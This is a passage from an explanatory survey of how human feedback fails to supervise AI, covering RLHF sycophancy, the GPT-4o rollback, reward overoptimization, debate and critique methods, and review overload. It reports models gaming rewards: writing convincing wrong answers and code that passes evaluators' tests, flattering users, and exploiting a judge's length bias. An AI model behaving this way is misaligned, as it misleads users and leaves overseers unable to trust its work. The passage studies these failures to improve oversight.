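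*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally describes how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then biases the policy. Its correction prevents training from increasing agreement with the user's stance, while keeping the policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce.

Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreeable replies is weak and depends on who is judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate agreement, such as confirming a correct claim, from inappropriate agreement. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user. In an earlier check, it matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable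 one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right, so the results don't support the simple explanation that annotators like flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model trained mostly on examples where the user is right could still learn to reward agreement in general. They suggest checking the balance of right and wrong users in the data before training, and giving more weight to examples where the user needs correcting.

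They also found sources of sycophancy other than human labels. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Training a small model with an AI judge whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy raised it by about 3 points compared with criteria that played those values down.

### The GPT-4o rollback

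People who use a chatbot may reward agreement more than paid annotators do. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which users rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and said they were more willing to use the models that gave them again. In another experiment it cites, participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

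In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

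Before launch, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the users' response. It finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

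The problem can't be attributed to the thumbs ratings alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The launch decision is clearer evidence about human judgement. A few testers' impressions conflicted with many users' ratings, and the testers were right. Including more users in the trial would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision, as with the annotators who were right only 40% of the time.

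OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. In an earlier note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, one default personality can't suit everyone. A better test for flattery would not resolve this, because it comes from differences in people's values.

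### Annotators' beliefs about the model

Even an unbiased annotator may misjudge what the model can do. Suppose one draft tells the nurse, "His kidney function is normal, so B is fine", and another tells her to check the result first. An annotator who believes the model can read patient records may reasonably prefer the first. If it can't, the annotator's choice rewards the model for claiming to know something it can't know.

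In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's beliefs about how well a simulated self-driving car drives affect their choices. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash chose the more cautious car more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

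The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. Dandekar and colleagues also analysed only the answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, from 46 people per group. The experiment is decent evidence that beliefs matter, but it doesn't show how much they matter for judgements of text.

A simulation shows that an agent can learn worse behaviour when labellers are wrong about how reliably it moves. The agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and simulated labellers compared its routes. When it always moved as intended, labels from a labeller who knew this led to an average score of 7.92. Labels from one who expected 30% of its moves to be random led to 1.71, presumably because they favoured needlessly cautious routes. When half its moves really were random, labels that assumed perfect control led to a score of −8.45, compared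 with −7.36 for labels based on the true rate, because the agent learned to walk too close to the edge. Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four settings.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about known limitations and regularly showing them what the current model does. The examples have to be representative, since a developer could steer the labels by hiding the model's failures. For the hospital assistant, adding "The assistant cannot see patient records" to the annotators' instructions would prevent the mistake about kidney results.

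### Annotators who use AI

An annotator can also paste both replies into a chatbot and submit its choice as her own. If five annotators do this with the same chatbot, the developer pays five times for the same judgement. Suppose the chatbot is right 70% of the time, like the people it replaces. The majority is then also right 70% of the time, instead of the 84% expected from five independent annotators. Three such annotators out of five are enough to lower it to 70%, because their identical votes already form a majority. With two, the majority is right 78% of the time.

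Labels that annotators take from a chatbot look excellent on agreement statistics. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of samples, compared with almost 80% for people. A sudden rise in agreement may therefore be a sign that annotators are using a chatbot. Their labels may also carry the chatbot's biases, including any bias towards long or agreeable replies.

Developers who knowingly use AI feedback can test the model that provides it and correct for its known faults. When annotators use AI without disclosing it, developers don't know which model was used or which labels it affected. Asking annotators to disclose any use of AI would help with the honest ones. Developers can also include pairs of responses that popular chatbots are known to judge wrongly, and look for annotators who make the same mistakes.

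## When people cannot tell good work from bad

Suppose the shortage of drug A lasts for weeks, and the pharmacist asks the assistant to plan how 30 wards should share the remaining stock. The assistant writes a 40-page plan, and she has ten minutes to approve it or send it back. She can tell whether it is clear and whether it mentions the kidney exception, but not whether its forecast of demand is sound. If developers train the assistant on verdicts like hers, they train it to write plans that look sound in a ten-minute review, whether or not they are.

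The main argument against relying on human feedback for very capable systems generalises from cases like this:

1. Training rewards outputs that the judge believes are good.
2. On hard tasks, what the judge believes and what is true come apart.
3. Optimisation favours outputs where they come apart in the output's favour.
4. So approval can rise while quality does not.

The conclusion is only that this can happen. How often it does depends on how far people's beliefs are from the truth and how strongly training exploits that gap.

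### What judges believe and what is true

RLHF rewards outputs that annotators believe are good, almost by design. The reward model learns from their choices, and its loss has no term for whether the preferred output was correct. Developers do have other sources of reward. Software can check a maths answer, and automatic checks avoid the problem for many tasks. Outcomes can also show that a judgement was wrong. If several wards run out of drug A in the third week, the hospital learns that the plan was bad, whatever the pharmacist thought of it. But outcomes like this are hard to use in training, because the shortage comes weeks after the pharmacist's verdict and staff may not be able to trace it to one page of the plan.

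Large recent experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing falsehoods in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied thousands of text conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change someone's view of a UK policy. The listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Across 13 conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These are only associations. The listeners were also asked to talk and then rate their agreement, not to check facts, so annotators whose job is to find errors should do better.

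People often misjudge a model's answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to read a model's answer to a question about a long passage and decide which of two options was correct. With three minutes per question, they were wrong 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best objection to this evidence is that the people judging had a time limit. The researchers knew the correct options because other people had worked them out without one, so the questions were not beyond human judgement. A developer could narrow the gap by paying for more careful verdicts, as long as somebody could judge the output in the time the developer can pay for. This does not help with work that nobody could judge however long they had, which is the case that matters most for very capable systems.

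### How optimisation finds the gap

An invented example shows how training can exploit the gap. On some hard type of question, a model writes three kinds of reply:

| Kind of reply | Share before training | Chance that a judge approves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong, with visible errors | 55% | 20% |
| Wrong but convincing | 5% | 90% |

The reward here is the chance of approval. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each share by exp(reward/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

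| | Approved replies | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 40% |
| β = 0.2 | 71% | 69% |
| β = 0.1 | 79% | 52% |
| β = 0.05 | 87% | 13% |

Mild optimisation mostly removes replies with visible errors, so approval and correctness rise together. Once those replies are gone, approval can rise further only if convincing wrong replies replace correct ones. The main objection to the argument's third step is that moderate optimisation does a lot of good, as it does in this example.

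Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights from the InstructGPT project in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the large model's score for the results, which they call the "gold" score.

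They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n outputs and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold scores then followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

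Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, a KL divergence of d² = 4. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it would reach the peak at about 148 outputs. Choosing from more outputs would give worse results, even though the proxy score would keep rising.

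Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked after about the same amount of drift. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

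Random noise alone would not produce such a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, this much extra gold score:

variance of gold score ÷ (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, that is half a point, which is less than hoped for but never negative. A falling gold score therefore suggests errors that the policy can find and repeat, though less regularly distributed noise could also contribute. Annotators' slips are closer to harmless noise, while their shared biases are closer to the harmful errors that a policy can repeat.

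The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiments varied the number of comparisons but did not produce an explicit law for the effect of that number, so a developer can't use them to work out how much drift a given dataset can support.

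The gold judge in these experiments was a model, so the curves show how a policy exploits a small model's failure to copy a larger one, not that it learns to fool people. A developer who could see the gold score would stop optimizing when it peaked. With human judges, the developer sees only their approval, which may keep rising after the quality of the work has peaked.

### Approval without correctness

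Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes real people easier to fool. They trained two models of about 7 billion weights, one to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and one to solve programming problems. They trained each model first to imitate good answers, then with PPO.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest available tests and 0 otherwise.

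Thirty-five evaluators then judged the answers to the reading questions, and ten students who knew Python judged the programs. The students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
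|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for its answer, while the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

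The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so their effort had not dropped. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so the increase was not due to a few people who were easily misled. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

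The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback than it looks, because the reward didn't include any human verdicts. In effect, the researchers trained the model to pass two easy tests, and it learned to pass them. They justify using this reward in place of human verdicts by showing that it correlated with evaluators' verdicts (r = 0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (r = 0.63). The reading results don't have this weakness, but the models were small and the time limits short. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary RLHF can raise approval without raising correctness, but it doesn't show how often this happens with current assistants.

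The same pattern can occur when an AI judges newer models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems and used a weaker Gemini model to judge whether each solution was right. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The researchers measured the fall with an answer key that they had withheld from the judge.

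### Easy and hard things to check

One reply to the argument is that checking work is often easier than producing it, which is why judging backflips worked. The pharmacist could not work out the best way to share the stock among 30 wards, but she can add up the allocations and confirm that they do not exceed the total.

How much this helps depends on what she has to establish. She can reject the plan after finding a single fault, such as a ward that appears twice. To approve it, she needs to know that it has no serious fault anywhere, and checking that could take as long as writing the plan. The programming students in Wen and colleagues' study could check programs with short tests, which take much less skill to write than the programs themselves. After training, the model wrote many wrong programs that passed the tests the students thought of. A developer can safely reward a model for passing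 an easy check only if passing guarantees what the developer wants, or at least if the model has no easier way to pass than doing the job well.

### Learning more than the supervisor knows

A capable model might also do better than its supervisor's labels. It may have learned in pretraining what correct answers look like, in which case imperfect labels only have to indicate that correct answers are wanted. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. The usual test comes from work by Burns and colleagues in 2023, which used a small model in place of the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it in three steps:

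1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels and measure its performance ("weak").
2. Fine-tune a large model on labels that the small model produced ("weak-to-strong").
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels ("ceiling").

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

If the three results are 60%, 75% and 90%, the large model has recovered half the gap, a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means it only matched its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the large model's final performance.

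The recent paper *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher model with 0.5 billion weights and a student model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents working in parallel recovered 0.97 within five days.

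That is an impressive result for automated research, but less so for supervision, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that scored them against the correct labels. A hospital supervising a system that knows more than its staff would have no correct labels to check against. The best method also worked on maths and programming, while another failed on programming. When the researchers applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they didn't draw out the model's knowledge well enough, and that the method may still work at that scale.

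Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested teachers on labeling data that differed from their training data. With 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the large student model did worse than its teacher. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when teacher and student were closer in size. This is a drawback because the method is meant for supervisors who are much less capable than the models they supervise.

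A student model can ignore its teacher's mistakes if they look random, but it can learn a regular mistake as easily as the truth. For example, if annotators reliably prefer long replies, a capable model may learn to predict that preference very well. Small models' mistakes may not be regular in the way people's are, so even a high score with a small model as the teacher would not show whether a student can ignore people's mistakes.

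### Critiques and smaller questions

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise work they could not judge well unaided. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list "expertise-limited verification" among five bottlenecks in human supervision and argue that alignment research needs ways to amplify people's judgements.

In the simplest method, a model writes a critique of the output. Given a critique such as "page 31 counts ward 12 twice", the pharmacist can check a single page, which is easier than judging whether the plan has any serious fault. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also reported problems that did not exist. Larger models were better critics,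 but they also wrote outputs that were harder to criticise, so a critic may not keep pace with the system it examines.

Elasky and colleagues tested critiques with AI judges on programming and logic problems. A critic was useful in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. One critique gave most of the benefit, and later rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic would also need to be better than a human judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A pharmacist who accepts a critique without checking it is relying on the critic instead of the original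 model.

Results with human judges are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which helping the judges gave no overall advantage over simpler ways of using the same model. It notes that in a 2022 experiment, a person working with a model did better than either alone. Outperforming the model alone is harder when the model is already very accurate, because a person can improve on it only by overruling it in the few places where it is wrong, and every mistaken correction makes the result worse.

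Decomposition instead splits a judgement into parts that a person can check one at a time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with an assistant for reviewing requests for rulings against defendants who have not responded to a lawsuit. The assistant assesses the case against each legal requirement and cites the documents behind its recommendation. In a controlled study with 66 law students, it helped most on requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents, where it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% compared with unaided review.

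These are the largest gains rather than the average ones, and the study tested the separate requirements and the citations only together. The hardest part of breaking down the task was also already done, because the law lists what a valid request must contain. Nobody has made such a list for the pharmacist's shortage plan. She could approve the allocation for each ward in turn and miss that all 30 depend on the same bad forecast.

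Both methods also rely on a model to help judge a model. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* argues that this makes the case for safety somewhat circular, because a system counts as safe only if the assistant that helped check it was safe. It suggests requiring approval from both unaided and AI-assisted judges before deployment as a partial remedy. This protects against an assistant that talks people out of sound doubts, but not against faults that neither group can find.

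### Debate

Debate is an attempt to avoid trusting the assistant. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a weaker judge decides which answer is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so the judge does not have to assume that either is honest. But the method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer.

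The newest results with human judges are moderately good. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not change accuracy significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

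An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above guessing between two statements, and a reward with so many errors would be a weak guide for training. Combining the judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also found that judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but little more than a quarter of judgements were that confident. Keeping only confident verdicts may work less well once a model has trained on them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, RLHF increased the number of wrong answers to reading questions that people accepted with complete confidence.

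Debate can also mislead. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or early information meant to anchor the reader's judgement. The researchers gave these devices equally often to the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, though no single device had a statistically significant effect.

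The researchers kept only the manipulated debates that moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. This filtering probably makes the effect larger than it would be for ordinary rhetoric. But training a debater to win also selects for rhetoric that sways judges, so these debates may be a fair guide to what a trained debater would produce.

The results also depend on who judges and what they already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, AI judges with no assigned beliefs gained little or nothing in most cases. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though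 this drop could be due to chance.

Earlier experiments also had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' review, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they couldn't fully consult. Debate later beat consultancy when only the debaters could see the text, but it gave no consistent gain when the judge and debaters had the same information. Some of its benefit therefore comes from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacks. That is useful, but it would not help the pharmacist, who can see the plan but cannot evaluate it.

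Consultancy may also be too easy to beat. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas an ordinary assistant would argue for the answer it rates as most likely. If that answer is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes the assistant is also right 90% of the time, far more often than the people who judged Carro and colleagues' debates. *Confirmation bias* reports that its researchers knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern frontier model that could choose its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment is not such a test, because they also assigned the consultant its answer. But a judge who believes whatever the model says provides no oversight, and would do worst with a model that had learned to argue for what people will accept.

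Training is therefore the more important test. Kenton and colleagues repeated their maths experiment with a critic, which was rewarded more when the weaker judge rejected a solution. The same model acted as both solver and critic. Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the answer key gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The sustained accuracy is more valuable than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

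This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias towards long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle fault. People might need similar protection, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far listeners changed their minds than the number of accurate claims.

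## How much human judgement can be supplied

The pharmacist could not judge the 40-page plan in ten minutes because it was hard to check. She may also be unable to check easy work if there is too much of it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

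### A million tasks a day

Suppose a company's AI agents finish a million tasks a day, and a person spends five minutes reviewing each one. The reviews take about 83,000 hours a day. A reviewer who works six hours a day gets through 72 tasks, so the company needs about 14,000 reviewers. Even at $12 an hour, their wages would come to about $1 million a day.

The obvious way to reduce the work is to review a random sample. The last three columns of this table show the chance that the day's sample includes at least one faulty task, for faults of different frequency.

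| Share reviewed | Reviewers needed | 1,000 faulty tasks a day | 10 faulty tasks a day | 1 faulty task a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13,889 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 1,389 | Almost 100% | 65% | 10% |
| 1% | 139 | Almost 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 14 | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |

If a system handles a million tasks a day, reviewing a 1% sample is enough to detect a common fault on the first day. But if a fault affects only ten tasks a day, reviewers will take about ten days on average to see it, by which time about 100 faulty tasks will have gone out. Even if reviewers find nothing wrong in 10,000 tasks, the true fault rate could still be as high as 0.03% (the upper end of a 95% interval), which is 300 tasks a day.

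Whether checking a sample of outputs is enough depends on the harm an error can do. A company can tolerate 100 clumsy emails before somebody notices the pattern, but not 100 wrong drug orders. Sampling helps estimate how often errors occur and leads to repairs, but it does almost nothing for a patient whose wrong order was outside the sample.

Reviewers could also work faster. At two and a half minutes per task, one person reviews 144 tasks a day instead of 72. If she notices 80% of faults at the slower pace and 50% at the faster one, she finds more faults in total because she reviews twice as many tasks. If she notices less than 40% at the faster pace, she finds fewer. In both cases her approval is less reliable, which is a problem if the company treats approval as a guarantee.

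### What a judgement costs

Published prices are mostly for simple judgements. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated the price of a human comparison from an earlier project's wage bill. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used paid workers to label TikTok comments for hate speech. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) estimates the price of labelling passages that a search might return, and *ACT as Human* (2025) estimates the price of labelling images.

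| Judgement | Price from a person | Price from a model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two replies | $1.30–1.55 | $0.01–0.02, including writing the replies | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Hate speech label | $0.083 | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Passage label | $0.09 | $0.00002 | *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation* |
| Image label | $0.08 | $0.004, including a self-check | *ACT as Human* |

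Human labelling costs about 20 to 4,000 times as much as machine labelling. Paying people to label 31 passages for each of 491,007 queries would cost about $1.37 million, compared with $339 for computing.

Harder judgements take much longer. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project on models that handle images, annotators needed more than eight minutes per question on average in one group of tasks. At an assumed rate of $60 an hour, eight minutes of an expert's time costs $8.

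Few prices for experts' answers and rubrics are public, so it is hard to tell how large the market in expert data is. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. In his example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and provides weekly deliveries for six weeks. Buyers often discard much of the data in the first batches and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

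Developers cannot always buy more judgements when they need them. Lambert writes that data companies have a limited supply of people and tend to favour large or well-known customers. Buyers have to book work on mathematics and coding weeks ahead. But comparisons are most useful on outputs from the current model, and labels that arrive late may apply to outputs from a model the developer has already replaced. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never contributes to a final model.

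### Many labels, little attention

A developer can also get more labels by asking annotators to hurry. In Xing's model, from *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, an annotator's chance of choosing one reply over another depends on the difference in their quality multiplied by her attention. The paper's main result is that uneven attention can make a reward model learn the wrong ranking, even when the majority chooses correctly on every pair.

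Suppose the best reply to the nurse, A, is long, and annotators skim it. Replies B and C are short, and C contains a glaring error. This version of Xing's example uses moderate values and no default preference:

| Pair | True difference in quality | Attention | Annotators who choose the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

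A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons scores A at about 0.98, B at about 1.11 and C at zero. Most annotators preferred A to both alternatives, but the model ranks B higher because B beat C decisively while A beat C only narrowly. The policy would then learn to write replies like B.

More labels of the same kind would only measure the three percentages more precisely. A larger reward model would not help either, because Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate quality from attention and habit. But the percentages are inconsistent, which is a warning sign. If one score per reply explained the choices, the log-odds of 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C would add up to 2.4 for A over C. Then 92% of annotators would choose A over C, but only 60% do.

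Xing looked for this sign in votes from Chatbot Arena. After he removed ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Inconsistency of this kind made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). A single score per model therefore cannot fully explain the votes, but the misfit is small. It weakens when ties count as half a win for each side, and could come from pooling different people and prompts rather than from inattention.

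Under the theory, a developer also needs a minimum number of labels to decide which of two replies is better. If their true difference is 1 and the chance of error must be at most 5%, the minimum is 4 labels when attention is 1 and 325 when it is 0.1. An annotator who rushes through ten times as many pairs may therefore supply less information than before. Response times were informative in the experiment with rotated bars, so recording them could help developers spot rushed work.

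### When code outgrew its reviewers

Software companies already have more AI output than their staff can easily review. He, Agarwal and colleagues followed one such company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the product.

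The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared the change in each person's monthly output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This removes lasting differences between people and changes that affected everybody. But because nobody assigned the tools at random, it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of a developer deciding to work differently in the month she adopted it.

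| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer roughly doubled. The researchers cautiously estimate that using AI multiplied it by about 1.5 and that company-wide changes account for the rest. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

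The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. AI-written pull requests were larger than others but just as likely to be merged. They took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the data support no more than that. A merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient. The share of reverts can fall simply because the total has grown, and the number of reverts per developer did rise. Neither measure detects unnoticed faults, outages, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company also had many new code repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other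 companies may gain less.

### Approval without reading

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Approval fatigue has a similar effect, because after enough routine requests a person presses "approve" by habit. Approval without comment could result from either, or from a careful review that found nothing wrong.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and these got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for pull requests written without AI. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They also quote OpenAI researcher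 Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

None of this measures how many more faults reviewers miss as their load increases. A company could measure that by mixing tasks with known faults into the queue. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted faults, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The company can then repeat the test on a busy day and compare the results. This takes little effort and would be more informative than counting approvals.

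Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which check the people instead of the output. An independent auditor picks a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand the design, the process and what the code does, but they don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does. If they fail, they stop developing that piece of work and hold back any release that depends on it until they can explain it. Repeated failures lead to wider suspensions.

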